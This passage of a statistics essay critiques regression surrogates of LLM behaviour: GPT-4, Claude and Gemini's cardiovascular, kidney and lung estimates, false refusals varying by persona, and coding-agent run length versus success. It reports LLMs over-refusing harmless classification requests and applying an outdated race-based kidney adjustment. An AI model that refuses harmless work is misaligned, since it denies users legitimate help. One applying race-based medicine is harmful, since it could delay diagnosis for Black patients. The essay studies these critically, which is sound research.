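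Each simulated patient's variables were drawn independently of one another, which keeps correlated features from distorting the coefficients but also produces implausible patients, such as one "without hypertension" whose systolic blood pressure is 168. The coefficients therefore describe how the LLMs actually responded, but partly to descriptions that a doctor would want corrected. The simulated patients are also very ill. Half have chronic kidney disease, compared with 1% of participants in UK Biobank, a long-running health study of British adults. Only about one in 190 is a non-smoker with no family history of heart disease and none of the five listed conditions.

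The surrogate fits healthy people badly. For a healthy 40-year-old woman with good test results, the published coefficients for GPT-4 give a ten-year risk of about −12%, though GPT-4 itself probably never gave a negative percentage. The surrogate is a straight line that suits people with three or four risk factors each, and it continues below zero for healthier people.

The table of coefficients also has a misleading label, "anti-hypertensive treatment", for a feature that adds 9.0 percentage points to GPT-4's estimate. The example prompt contains the phrase "without hypertension" and doesn't mention treatment. A reader could conclude that GPT-4 counts blood pressure drugs as a risk factor, when the coefficient measures its response to the disease.

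### What one unit means

The coefficient for waist-hip ratio, in percentage points of risk per unit of the ratio, is 0.426 for GPT-4 and 3.948 for Claude. A one-unit change is unrealistic, since the middle half of UK Biobank participants have ratios between 0.80 and 0.93. An increase of 0.1, which is large for this ratio, adds 0.04 points to GPT-4's estimate and 0.4 points to Claude's, so the ninefold difference between the coefficients amounts to about a third of a point of risk.

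A fairer way to compare variables is to multiply each coefficient by a typical difference between people. The table uses the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles in UK Biobank. (Standardisation does the same job with the standard deviation.)

| Variable | Typical difference | GPT-4 coefficient | Effect in points: GPT-4 | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 13 years | 0.784 | 10.2 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
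| Systolic blood pressure | 25 mmHg | 0.084 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| LDL cholesterol | 44 mg/dL | 0.040 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Creatinine | 0.22 mg/dL | 1.195 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Waist-hip ratio | 0.13 | 0.426 | 0.06 | 0.51 | −0.04 |
| Uric acid | 1.8 mg/dL | 0.035 | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.08 |

For GPT-4, creatinine has a coefficient 14 times that of blood pressure, but typical differences in blood pressure between people change the risk estimate eight times as much as typical differences in creatinine. Age outweighs everything else in the table for all three LLMs.

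Comparing coefficients between LLMs is reasonable here because all three answered questions about the same simulated patients. But GPT-4's estimates vary more overall, which makes most of its coefficients larger. Dividing each coefficient by the same LLM's coefficient for age removes this difference in scale. Diabetes then raises the estimated risk as much as 19 years of ageing for GPT-4, 13 for Claude and 8 for Gemini. For atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, the figures are 9, 12 and 11 years. The LLMs therefore differ in more than scale, since Gemini gives atrial fibrillation more weight than diabetes and the other two give it less.

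### Is the sign reversal real?

High uric acid is associated with more cardiovascular disease. Its coefficient is positive for GPT-4 (0.035) and Claude (0.053) but negative for Gemini (−0.046, 95% confidence interval −0.071 to −0.021). Han and colleagues take the negative coefficient as a sign that Gemini has encoded an inverse relationship.

The interval is probably too narrow, because the regression seems to have counted the ten answers about each patient as ten independent observations. GPT-4's interval for diabetes extends only 0.054 points either side of the estimate. With 20,000 independent rows, an interval that narrow would require an $R^2$ of at least 0.97, but the highest Han and colleagues report for this experiment is 0.876. The reported figures are consistent with 200,000 rows, the total when each answer is counted separately.

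At temperature 0 the ten answers are likely to be nearly identical, so correcting for repeated prompts makes the intervals about 3.2 times as wide. Gemini's interval for uric acid would then run from about −0.13 to 0.03, which includes zero. GPT-4's intervals for uric acid and waist-hip ratio would also include zero. Claude's interval for waist-hip ratio would remain clearly positive, at 3.3 to 4.6.

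Even if real, the reversal is tiny. A typical difference in uric acid lowers Gemini's estimate by 0.08 points, less than the 0.1-point rounding specified in the prompt. The results support the weaker claim that Gemini's estimates hardly depend on uric acid when the prompt also lists 19 other facts.

### Predicting heart attacks and predicting GPT-4

Han and colleagues also applied the surrogates to 357,113 UK Biobank participants, of whom 6.4% had a heart attack or an ischaemic stroke (one caused by a blocked artery) within ten years. They measured performance with the C-index, which is calculated from pairs of people in which one is known to have had the event earlier. It is the share of those pairs in which the model assigned that person the higher risk. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

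GPT-4's surrogate scored 0.736, compared with 0.727 for the Pooled Cohort Equations, a standard American risk score, and 0.720 for the older Framingham score. The surrogate's advantage seems to come from its extra variables, since a version restricted to the variables in the Pooled Cohort Equations scored 0.724.

This is a good result for a formula fitted without any real patient data, and it suggests that GPT-4's answers contain sound medical information. Poor predictions, however, wouldn't necessarily have meant that the surrogate failed to approximate GPT-4, because a faithful surrogate of an LLM with mistaken medical beliefs would also predict disease badly. Han and colleagues assume that they would when they treat the result as support for the surrogate as an explanation.

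The paper's stroke experiment shows that the C-index is a poor measure of a surrogate's fidelity to its LLM. The surrogates for GPT-4, Claude and Gemini scored 0.711, 0.713 and 0.712, and the standard stroke score 0.712. Yet atrial fibrillation adds 4.0 points of stroke risk in GPT-4's surrogate and 9.8 in Claude's, while diabetes adds 7.3 points in GPT-4's and 5.0 in Claude's. If someone had swapped the labels on these two surrogates, the C-indexes would not have exposed the error.

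The C-index also depends only on the order of the estimates, so it can't show whether they are too high or too low. GPT-4's surrogate gave UK Biobank participants an average risk of 13.7%, about twice the rate at which they had heart attacks and strokes. The error might come from GPT-4's own estimates or from the surrogate.

Han and colleagues report one measure of fidelity, an $R^2$ between 0.683 and 0.876 for the three LLMs on cardiovascular risk. They calculated it on the same patients they used for fitting, but with 20,000 patients and so few coefficients, new patients simulated in the same way should give nearly the same value. At the lower end, the surrogate leaves almost a third of the variation in the LLM's estimates unexplained. If the LLM gives the same answer each time at temperature 0, little of this can be random variation, so most of it probably comes from curved relationships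 and interactions that the straight-line formula leaves out.

They give no fidelity figure for real patients because they didn't send UK Biobank records to the LLMs in this study, citing privacy and the risk that an LLM had seen the data in training. In an earlier study by the same group, *Evaluation of GPT-4 for 10-year cardiovascular risk prediction*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 directly about 47,468 UK Biobank participants. Its median risk estimate was 18.0%, compared with 13.0% for the later surrogate in the larger sample. The comparison is rough because the prompts listed different variables and the temperature was 0.4, but it is no evidence that the surrogate reproduces GPT-4's answers for ordinary people.

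GPT-4's direct answers ranked patients slightly less well than the Pooled Cohort Equations did, scoring 0.725 against 0.733 on a measure closely related to the C-index. The later surrogate, which used more variables, ranked them slightly better than the same equations. A surrogate can thus be more accurate than the LLM it imitates, much as Dawes found with models of human judges. Part of the reason may be that GPT-4's estimates tend to cluster at a few values, which Han and colleagues call "streaking". The surrogate spreads its risk estimates smoothly, and Han and colleagues count this as an advantage. It helps a doctor who wants to rank patients, but it makes the surrogate less faithful for an auditor, because the clustering is part of how GPT-4 behaves.

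The choice of temperature reflects the same priority. Han and colleagues compared six temperatures for GPT-4 by the share of answers in a usable format, the surrogate's C-index, and how close the surrogate's average prediction came to the actual rate of disease. The differences were minimal, and none of these criteria measures how well the surrogate matches GPT-4.

### Race in kidney and lung estimates

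Doctors estimate how well the kidneys filter blood from creatinine, age and sex. A widely used equation from 2009 also multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients. Its 2021 replacement dropped race, because medical societies had rejected the assumption behind the adjustment. In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) questioned four commercial LLMs about eight scenarios involving race. Several still recommended the old adjustment. Han and colleagues used a surrogate to measure the size of the adjustment.

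The researchers stated race in each prompt and fitted a multiplicative formula of the same form as the medical equations. The factor for Black patients was 1.153 for GPT-4, 1.227 for Claude and 1.008 for Gemini. Doctors commonly treat a kidney function estimate below 60 as a sign of kidney disease. If a White patient's estimate is 55, the same test results for a Black patient would give about 63 from GPT-4's surrogate and 67 from Claude's, which could delay a diagnosis.

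This is the most convincing result in the study. The effect is large compared with any plausible error in the intervals, and race was independent of the other variables, so differences in creatinine or age can't explain the factor. The formula also fits well, with an $R^2$ between 0.840 and 0.957.

Gemini's factor of 1.008 is harder to interpret because it is an average. Gemini might raise every estimate for a Black patient by 0.8%, or it might apply the full 2009 adjustment in about one answer in twenty and leave it out of the rest. The second would matter far more to the patients affected. Sending each prompt twice, with only the race changed, would show which is true.

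A low factor on one task does not guarantee a low factor on another. In a similar experiment on lung capacity, Gemini's surrogate subtracted 0.24 litres for Black men of the same age and height as White men, and Claude's subtracted 0.44 litres. GPT-4's subtracted only 0.01 litres for total capacity in a forced breath, but 0.26 litres for the amount exhaled in the first second. An auditor who tested only one of these quantities would have judged GPT-4 very differently depending on which one they chose.

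### "Encoded knowledge" or answers to one prompt?

Han and colleagues describe their coefficients as measurements of the knowledge encoded in an LLM. On a narrower reading, the coefficients summarise the LLM's answers to one form of question, with the facts in a fixed order and a bare number as the reply. If the diabetes coefficient measures encoded knowledge, it should stay roughly the same however the analyst asks, whereas a summary of answers may change with the prompt.

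One of the supplementary results bears on this. Han and colleagues repeated the GPT-4 experiment with fewer variables:

| GPT-4 coefficient, in points | 20 variables | 8 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Male sex | 6.2 | 13.5 |
| Current smoker | 5.4 | 9.0 |
| Diabetes | 14.6 | 10.8 |
| Hypertension | 9.0 | 3.8 |

The variables are independent, so leaving some out of a linear fit barely alters the other coefficients. These changes must therefore come from GPT-4's answers to the shorter prompts. If the prompt doesn't mention kidney disease, a good estimator would give hypertension more weight, because hypertension makes kidney disease more likely. GPT-4 gave it less than half the weight it had with the longer prompts. At the least, there is no single number for how strongly GPT-4 links hypertension to heart disease.

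Han and colleagues report no test with reworded prompts and leave other prompting strategies to future work. Other studies give reason to expect that rewording would affect the results. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) cites earlier work in which the performance of clinical LLMs varied by 8–50% with phrasing and by 5–18% with the order of information.

Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, come closer to testing coefficients. They asked four LLMs for the hospitalisation risk of 50 simulated psychiatric patients, adding as many as 50 irrelevant facts, such as eye colour. They then used a regression to estimate how much further the scores moved from their starting values with each batch of facts. This slope differed significantly between a neutral prompt and one that asked for formal logic for Claude Sonnet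 4.6 and GPT-4o mini, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3. The logical prompt also required the contributions of the facts to add up exactly, so it changed the task as well as the wording.

Han and colleagues argue that their approach depends little on how the prompt is phrased and that it resolves the inconsistency of LLM answers. A fitted formula returns the same number every time for the same inputs, but only because it runs without the LLM. The prompt's wording still affects the formula through the LLM answers used to fit it.

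Han and colleagues could have tested the broader claim with the same 200,000 queries per LLM. Repeating the same prompt ten times at temperature 0 adds little information. They could instead have asked about each patient once in each of ten wordings, fitted a surrogate to the answers to each wording and compared the coefficients.

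## Refusals: regression coefficients for personas, tasks and models

A refusal is a yes/no output, so analysts usually fit a logistic regression to it. The coefficients are harder to interpret than the percentage points in the medical study, partly because some LLMs refuse most requests of a certain kind while others refuse none.

*No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) studies false refusals, where an LLM turns down a harmless request. It examines how much these depend on a persona named in the prompt, such as "a Muslim person", and how much on the experimenter's other choices.

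### Two million responses

Each prompt was a question about how a certain kind of person would classify a text, for example "Would a Muslim person classify the following text as offensive or not offensive?" The study used 15 personas, nine wordings and three tasks: judging offensiveness, judging politeness, and natural language inference (NLI), which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

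The researchers drew ten random combinations of persona and wording for each of about 12,700 texts, because using every combination would have taken 135 prompts per text. They sent the 127,010 prompts to 16 open LLMs at temperature 0, which gave just over two million responses. The LLMs were small and medium-sized Llama, Qwen and Gemma models from 2023 and 2024.

On average, the LLMs refused 1.37% of NLI prompts, 5.64% of politeness prompts and 14.68% of offensiveness prompts. Refusal rates on the offensiveness task ranged from 0% for Qwen2.5-32B to 87.36% for Llama2-13B, and the two Llama 2 models produced about 70% of all refusals on that task.

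Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues first ranked the factors with a sensitivity index. For a yes/no output, the index reflects how far the refusal rate moves from its overall average once one factor is known. The choice of LLM ranked highest, followed by task, persona and wording. This order partly reflects which LLMs they tested. Without the two Llama 2 models, the highest refusal rate on offensiveness would have been 23.45%, and the choice of LLM would probably have had a smaller lead over the other factors.

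They then fitted a single regularised logistic regression with all four factors. Some of its coefficients:

| Category | Compared with | Coefficient | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | NLI | 4.16 | 64 |
| Politeness | NLI | 2.06 | 7.8 |
| Black person | atheist | 2.62 | 13.7 |
| White person | atheist | 2.18 | 8.8 |
| Transgender woman | atheist | 1.37 | 3.9 |
| Man | atheist | −0.06 | 0.94 |
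| Wording 6 | wording 1 | −1.97 | 0.14 |
| Gemma-2B | Llama2-13B | −8.58 | 0.0002 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B | Llama2-13B | −19.34 | 0.000000004 |

The wording coefficients may reflect a labelling error. A program counted a response as a refusal if it began with any phrase on a list that includes "no," as well as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". Wordings 1 and 3 ask "Would a … classify" and allow a free answer, so "No, a Muslim person would not find this offensive" would count as a refusal. These two wordings have the highest coefficients, 0 and −0.46. Wording 2 also allows a free answer but isn't phrased as a yes/no question, and its coefficient is −1.64, close to those of the wordings that demand only a label. LLMs may in fact refuse wordings 1 and 3 more often, but the researchers did not check the labels by hand. Reading a few hundred responses would show whether the labels are correct.

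### An odds ratio of four in a billion

Taken literally, the coefficient of −19.34 means that the odds of refusal for the two Qwen2.5 models are four billionths of those for Llama2-13B. 127,010 prompts per LLM are too few to measure such a ratio.

We can check it using the published refusal rates. All 16 LLMs received the same prompts, so for those that rarely refuse, the coefficient should be roughly a constant plus the logarithm of the number of refusals. In the table, we set the constant using Gemma-2B and predict the other LLMs' coefficients from it.

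| LLM | Refusals, from the published rates | Predicted coefficient | Reported coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | 193 | −7.97 | −7.98 |
| Gemma-7B | 128 | −8.38 | −8.40 |
| Gemma-2B | 105 | (used to set the constant) | −8.58 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 47 | −9.38 | −9.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89 | −8.74 | −19.34 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 | no finite value | −19.34 |

The rule works well for the first four LLMs but fails badly for Qwen2.5-7B. Either that model's published refusal rate of 0.19% on offensiveness or its coefficient must be wrong. Since the coefficient is identical to that of Qwen2.5-32B, the regression data probably contained no refusals from either model.

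Qwen2.5-32B is a case of separation, which occurs when a feature or combination of features perfectly divides the cases with one outcome from those with the other. As in the regressions on planted preferences, the best-fitting coefficient is infinite unless a penalty keeps it finite. Here it would be minus infinity, because one category contains no refusals.

By the same rule, a coefficient of −12 implies about three refusals in 127,010 prompts, with a 5% chance of seeing none if the prompts were independent. A coefficient of −19.34 implies 0.002 refusals. The data therefore support only the claim that the coefficient is below about −12. The exact value depends on the penalty, or on when the fitting program stopped. If the penalty is on the squares of the coefficients, a penalty ten times weaker would move the estimate to about −21.5, and one ten times stronger would move it to about −17.2.

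Šinkovec, Heinze and colleagues (2021), in *To tune or not to tune*, show how arbitrary the result can be with an example of 100 cases. The event occurred in nine of the 80 cases with a certain feature and in none of the 20 without it. When they chose the penalty by cross-validation, the feature's coefficient was 13.94. When they fixed the penalty in advance, assuming that the odds ratio probably lay between 1/4 and 4, the coefficient was 1.54. Yet the two models gave similar predictions. Both put the probability of the event at 11% for cases with the feature, and for cases without it the cross-validated model gave 0% and the other 3%. When they changed the outcome of one of the 20 cases, cross-validation selected the strongest penalty available and the coefficient fell to 0.06.

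Separation also makes significance tests unreliable. The two coefficients of −19.34 are by far the largest in the regression, yet they are among the few not marked as significant. With 0.002 expected refusals, the usual formula gives a standard error of about 21, which is larger than the coefficient. *Evaluating variable selection methods for multivariable regression models* recommends looking for extremely large standard errors as a simple check for separation. It then applies Firth's correction, a penalty that keeps the estimates finite without tuning. In the example of 100 cases, this correction gave 1.7. For an LLM that never refused, though, "0 refusals in 127,010 prompts" is more informative than any coefficient.

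### Changing the reference category

A categorical feature with 16 values gets 15 coefficients, each of which compares one value with the omitted one. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues omitted Llama2-13B, which refused most often, so every other LLM has a negative coefficient. If they had omitted Gemma2-27B instead, the same fit would read:

| LLM | Relative to Llama2-13B | Relative to Gemma2-27B |
|---|---|---|
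| Llama2-13B | 0 | 5.17 |
| Llama2-7B | −0.47 | 4.70 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | −3.11 | 2.06 |
| Gemma2-27B | −5.17 | 0 |
| Gemma-2B | −8.58 | −3.41 |

Changing the reference LLM can change the sign of Qwen1.5-32B's coefficient, but the predictions and the differences between LLMs stay the same. A penalty can alter them slightly because it pulls every coefficient towards the reference. The same applies to personas. The Asian persona has a coefficient of 0.89 relative to the atheist persona and −1.29 relative to the White one, so listing it among personas that "increase refusal" is misleading unless the comparison is named.

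Significance marks depend on the reference too. The woman persona's coefficient of 0.01 has no mark, which means only that it did not differ significantly from the atheist persona, the reference. It may still differ from a prompt with no persona. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues separately compared prompts with and without personas on the offensiveness task. Leaving personas out lowered Gemma2-9B's refusal rate from 13.18% to about 0.03% and Llama2-13B's from 87.36% to about 75%.

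### Significant differences of a fraction of a point

The man persona's coefficient of −0.06 is significant at the 1% level. Averaged over LLMs and tasks, the refusal rate was 4.32% for this persona and 4.49% for the atheist persona. With over 130,000 responses for each, a regression can detect this difference of 0.17 percentage points, but few people would need to act on a difference that small.

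Treating repeated runs as independent rows can also make chance differences look significant, as with the ten answers per patient in the medical study. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues ran each prompt only once per LLM, but each text still produced 160 responses. This affects the task coefficients most, since each text belongs to only one task, and the persona coefficients less, since a new persona was drawn for each version of a text. The bigger problem for personas is that their effects differ between LLMs. Llama 2, 3 and 3.1 refused most often for Black and White personas, whereas Qwen1.5-32B refused most often for non-binary and transgender ones. The regression can't represent this difference because it has one coefficient per persona for all 16 LLMs. A confidence interval meant to cover other LLMs would have to come from resampling whole LLMs, and it would be much wider.

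### Separate regressions and shrinking odds ratios

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Prompt-Driven Chinese Large Language Models*, began with Alibaba's Qwen-Turbo and later added DeepSeek, Ernie and Hunyuan. Each prompt told the LLM to speak as one of 87 personas and asked it about one of 240 social groups, using one of six templates that ranged from "Say something good about" to "Say something toxic about". The researchers ran each prompt three times at temperature 1 and counted it as refused only if the LLM refused all three times. A prompt that the LLM refuses in 70% of runs therefore counts as refused only 34% of the time.

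The researchers fitted three separate regressions, one each for persona category, social group category and template, partly to avoid correlated features. Because they combined every persona with every group and template, that risk was small, and leaving two factors out of each regression doesn't cause confounding.

In the Qwen-only version, "Say something harmful about" had a coefficient of 4.63 relative to "Say something about". Liu and colleagues report this as a 99% increase in the probability of refusal, but they seem to have put the coefficient into the logistic formula without the intercept. The coefficient corresponds to an odds ratio of 103, which raises the neutral template's refusal rate from about 1% to a little over 50%, an increase of about 50 percentage points.

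Even with this corrected, a coefficient from a separate regression isn't comparable with one from a joint regression, because odds ratios are non-collapsible. In the invented drug log, leaving out a second cause of refusal, unrelated to drug names, lowered the odds ratio for drug names from 21 to 11. The lower figure is calculated from refusal rates averaged over the omitted cause, and *Marginal and Conditional Confounding Using Logits* calls it a marginal odds ratio. According to *Making apples from oranges*, the two kinds of odds ratio differ even in an ideal randomised trial, however large.

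The reason is that odds, $p/(1-p)$, are a curved function of the probability. In that log, the refusal rates without a drug name were 10% and 50%, which average 30%, but the odds at 30% (0.43) are lower than the average of the two odds (0.56). Differences don't have this problem, because the difference between two averages equals the average of the differences, provided both personas appear with the same mix of templates. *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework* states this condition as no association between the omitted variable and the exposure, which here is the persona. Pearce (2026), in *Collapsibility in case-control studies*, notes that ratios of probabilities are collapsible too.

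In the persona study, the Black persona has an odds ratio of 13.7 relative to the atheist one in the joint regression. The average refusal rates for the same responses, 14.67% and 4.49%, differ by about 10 percentage points and give an odds ratio of only 3.7. Personas were spread almost evenly over LLMs, tasks and wordings, so confounding can't explain the gap between the two odds ratios. Most of the gap comes from adding strong predictors of refusal to the regression, though the single persona coefficient for all 16 LLMs may also contribute.

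### The probability of a refusal phrase as the target

An analyst who can see an LLM's probabilities can replace the yes/no target with the log-probability that the response begins with a refusal phrase. The log-probability is finite for every prompt, even if the LLM never refuses, so separation can't occur. It also measures how close the LLM came to refusing, without repeated runs.

*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) predicts the log-probability that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct assigns to "I can't". It uses ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on squared coefficients. The 75 features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses an LLM's internal activity as many features, few of which are active at once. These features require access to the LLM's internals, but the same log-probability can be the target of a regression on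 ordinary logged features.

The phrase is a limited proxy for refusal, since only about 88% of refusals open with it. Given one refused and one answered prompt, the surrogate scored the refused one higher 76.4% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. With a chosen cut-off, it correctly classified 69.6% of test prompts in a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, but always predicting an answer would have scored 68.0%. On harmful prompts split equally between refused and answered, it reached 63.9%.

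The logarithm may be part of the problem. A fall in log probability from −0.1 to −3 lowers the phrase's probability from 90% to 5%, which changes what the LLM does. A fall from −10 to −30 changes practically nothing, yet it counts for nearly 50 times as much in squared error. The fitted coefficients can therefore depend mostly on differences between prompts that the LLM would almost never refuse with this phrase.

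The regression also has no intercept. If none of the 75 features is active, it predicts a log-probability of 0, which means certain refusal. The features are never negative, so most of the coefficients have to be negative to bring the predictions down to realistic values. Habibi and colleagues found that nearly all of the largest coefficients were negative and attribute several to gaps in the LLM's safety behaviour, but the missing intercept could produce the same pattern. They have separate evidence of a gap for a feature that responds to requests about religious and ethnic groups, since the refusal rate fell from 36.9% at medium activation to 26.7% at high activation. The largest positive coefficient, which they call an artefact of the penalty, belongs to a feature that is negatively correlated with refusal.

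Their cut-offs, near −28 in two of the three main experiments, need similar caution. They correspond to a probability below one in a trillion, and Habibi and colleagues take this as a sign that the phrase is improbable even for prompts the LLM refuses. But they also report an average probability of 0.631 for the phrase on harmful prompts, so the low cut-offs probably describe the regression's predictions rather than the LLM's behaviour.

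### What a persona effect means

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues assigned personas at random, so they can say that changing "an atheist person" to "a Black person" raised the refusal rate by about 10 points, averaged over their LLMs and tasks. They also suggest, though the regression doesn't show it, that the persona effects reveal biases in the LLMs' alignment strategies or safety mechanisms, and that vulnerable groups are particularly affected.

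The prompts asked the LLMs to guess how members of a group would judge a text. An LLM trained to avoid racial stereotypes might refuse to answer for any racial group. The White persona's coefficient, the second highest, is consistent with this. Such refusals would be a different fault from refusing to help Black users. To separate the two, an experimenter could have the user mention their own race and then ask for an ordinary classification. If refusals still rose for Black users, that would be evidence of unequal treatment. Identifying the computations that produce the refusals would require experiments on the LLM's internal activity.

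## Coding-agent runs: a relationship that reverses when task difficulty is held fixed

Random assignment ruled out most confounding in the persona study, but nobody assigns the length of a coding agent's run. A coding agent is an LLM inside a program, called a framework, that lets it work on a programming task in steps, such as reading files, editing code and running tests. The agent sees the result of each step before it chooses the next. Analysts use logs of these steps to find out what distinguishes successful runs from failed ones. Success depends on the task as well as the agent, so task difficulty can confound the effect of any feature that varies with it.

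### Are failed runs longer?

In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025), Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues compared three agents on two versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source Python projects. For every agent on both versions, failed runs were longer on average than successful ones. The difference ranged from 12.6% for SWE-agent on the Lite version (178 steps against 158) to 82.5% for OpenHands on the Verified version (99 steps against 54). They suggest that stopping runs early could save computation. However, they averaged over all tasks, and a hard task can make a run both longer and less likely to succeed.

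In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) collected 9,374 runs by 19 agents, built from 8 frameworks and 14 LLMs, on the same 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Nearly every agent attempted every task once, so they could hold either the agent or the task fixed.

For each of the 19 agents, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14.0% to 111.9%. Each difference was significant at p < 0.001 in a Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the lengths. This comparison does not control for task difficulty. Agents fail mostly on harder tasks, and all 19 took more steps on tasks that fewer agents solved.

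With the task fixed, the result reversed. On the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6. Successful runs were longer on 263 of these tasks (63%), and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on the differences gave p = 1.9 × 10⁻⁹. Successful runs were therefore about 11% longer. (The 10.0% in the paper is the amount by which failed runs were shorter.)

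This comparison doesn't control for which agent produced each run. The agents that solve a given task tend to be the better ones, and if better agents also take more steps, successful runs will be longer even if length has no effect. Suppose one agent always takes 50 steps and solves 80% of tasks, while another always takes 30 steps and solves 40%, independently of the first. On tasks that only one of them solves, the successful run will be the longer one 86% of the time.

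The tiny p-value doesn't solve this problem, because the same 19 agents appear in all 416 comparisons. One strong agent with unusually long runs can push the difference in the same direction on hundreds of tasks. The test is good evidence about how these 19 agents would behave on other tasks, but much weaker evidence about other agents.

Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that run length reflects both task difficulty and the agent's capability, and that it shouldn't be used on its own to detect failures. Their evidence supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show that longer runs are better once difficulty is controlled, because differences between agents could produce the reversal.

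### The reversal in an invented table

An invented log of 200 runs shows how pooling tasks can reverse a relationship:

| Tasks | Short runs that succeed | Long runs that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 64 of 80 (80%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Hard | 4 of 20 (20%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| All | 68 of 100 (68%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |

Long runs have a success rate ten percentage points higher than short runs on both easy and hard tasks. In the pooled data, their success rate is 26 points lower, because 80% of long runs are on hard tasks, compared with 20% of short runs. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

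A linear regression with both features recovers the table exactly:

$$\text{success rate} = 0.80 + 0.10\,\text{Long} - 0.60\,\text{Hard}.$$

If the analyst leaves out difficulty, the coefficient for length becomes 0.10 − 0.60 × 0.60 = −0.26. The same arithmetic gave prompt length a false effect on refusals when the log didn't record drug names. The true effect in that case was zero, but here leaving out difficulty reverses the sign of a real difference.

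The coefficient for length in a logistic surrogate also changes sign, from −1.08 (standard error 0.30) when difficulty is left out of the model to 0.64 (standard error 0.48) when it is included. The first is clearly significant and the second isn't, so an analyst who used significance to choose between them would choose the misleading one.

Permutation importance doesn't reveal the error either. A surrogate fitted to length alone predicts success for short runs and failure for long ones. Its accuracy is 63%, and shuffling length lowers this to 50%, so length has an importance of 0.13. With difficulty added, the surrogate predicts success on every easy task and failure on every hard one, whatever the length. Its accuracy rises to 77% and the importance of length falls to zero, even though long runs succeed ten percentage points more often than short ones at both difficulty levels.

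### One intercept per task and one per agent

Real tasks don't come labelled easy or hard, and recorded features can be poor substitutes for such labels. Every agent in the study by Mehtiyev and Assunção failed on the same 55 of the 500 tasks. Twelve of these needed changes to at most ten lines in a single file, and human annotators had estimated that each would take less than an hour. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared the twelve with 25 similarly small tasks that every agent solved. Of 90 task features, five differed between the two groups at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce, although one had a p-value below 0.001.

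The analyst can avoid having to measure difficulty by giving every task its own intercept, and every agent too:

$$\log\frac{p_{at}}{1-p_{at}} = \alpha_a + \gamma_t + \beta L_{at}.$$

Here $p_{at}$ is the probability that agent $a$ solves task $t$, and $L_{at}$ is the length of its run. The intercept $\gamma_t$ accounts for everything about the task that is the same for all agents, including unrecorded features, and the intercept $\alpha_a$ accounts for the agent's general ability.

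The linear version of this regression is easier to picture. If every agent has attempted every task, $\beta$ depends only on the part of each run's length that the averages don't explain,

$$L_{at} - \bar L_a - \bar L_t + \bar L.$$

Suppose an agent averages 60 steps, a task averages 50 and all runs together average 45. The expected length of this agent's run on this task is 60 + 50 − 45 = 65 steps, so a run of 75 is ten steps longer than expected. The coefficient shows whether runs that are longer than expected for their agent and task also succeed more often than expected.

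In the logistic version, a task that every agent solved, or that none did, has an infinite best-fitting intercept, as did the LLM that never refused. Only the 416 tasks with mixed results therefore provide information about $\beta$. Estimating each task's intercept from only a few runs also exaggerates $\beta$. Two runs per task would roughly double it, while 19 would inflate it by only about 5%. Conditional logistic regression avoids this bias by comparing runs within each task without estimating the task's intercept.

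Some analysts instead treat the runs on one task as a correlated cluster. *WorkWorlds* (2026), an evaluation of agents in a simulated company, did this in a logistic regression with the experimental condition and the agent as features. It had only eight tasks, too few to estimate reliably how much tasks vary, as a mixed-effects model would require. Clustering helps produce confidence intervals that account for the correlation between runs, but it doesn't generally remove confounding by task, so an analyst who wants to interpret the coefficient of run length still needs task intercepts.

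Mehtiyev and Assunção report their two comparisons separately and don't give a regression of this kind. Even a positive $\beta$ wouldn't show that longer runs cause success. An agent that misreads a bug report may make a quick, wrong fix and stop, while one that understands it goes on to run more tests. Understanding affects both length and success, but neither intercept captures it because it varies from run to run. Success can also lengthen a run, because an agent may take extra steps to confirm a working fix. Like the length of a reply in a refusal log, the length of a run is known only after the run ends.

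It is difficult for an experimenter to make runs longer without changing anything else. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) reports that raising the reasoning effort of GPT-5.5 from medium to extra high increased its average number of actions from 24.2 to 43.4, with the same LLM and framework. If success also rose, the cause might be better reasoning rather than the extra actions. Randomly assigning a limit on the number of steps would be a cleaner test. It would show what agents lose when they have to stop early, but not whether they would benefit from taking more steps than they choose to.

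### Reading before editing, and running tests

Mehtiyev and Assunção argue that the structure of a run is a better guide to success than its length. They report three rank correlations with the share of tasks an agent solved:

| Behaviour | Correlation with success rate |
|---|---|
| Number of steps before the first edit | +0.68 |
| Share of the first ten steps spent on edits | −0.78 |
| Share of the whole run spent on validation, such as running tests | +0.50 |

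The agents attempted the same tasks, so the better agents didn't get easier work. But each correlation is across 19 agents and doesn't control for differences between their LLMs. A stronger LLM might read more before editing and also write better fixes, even if the reading doesn't improve the fixes.

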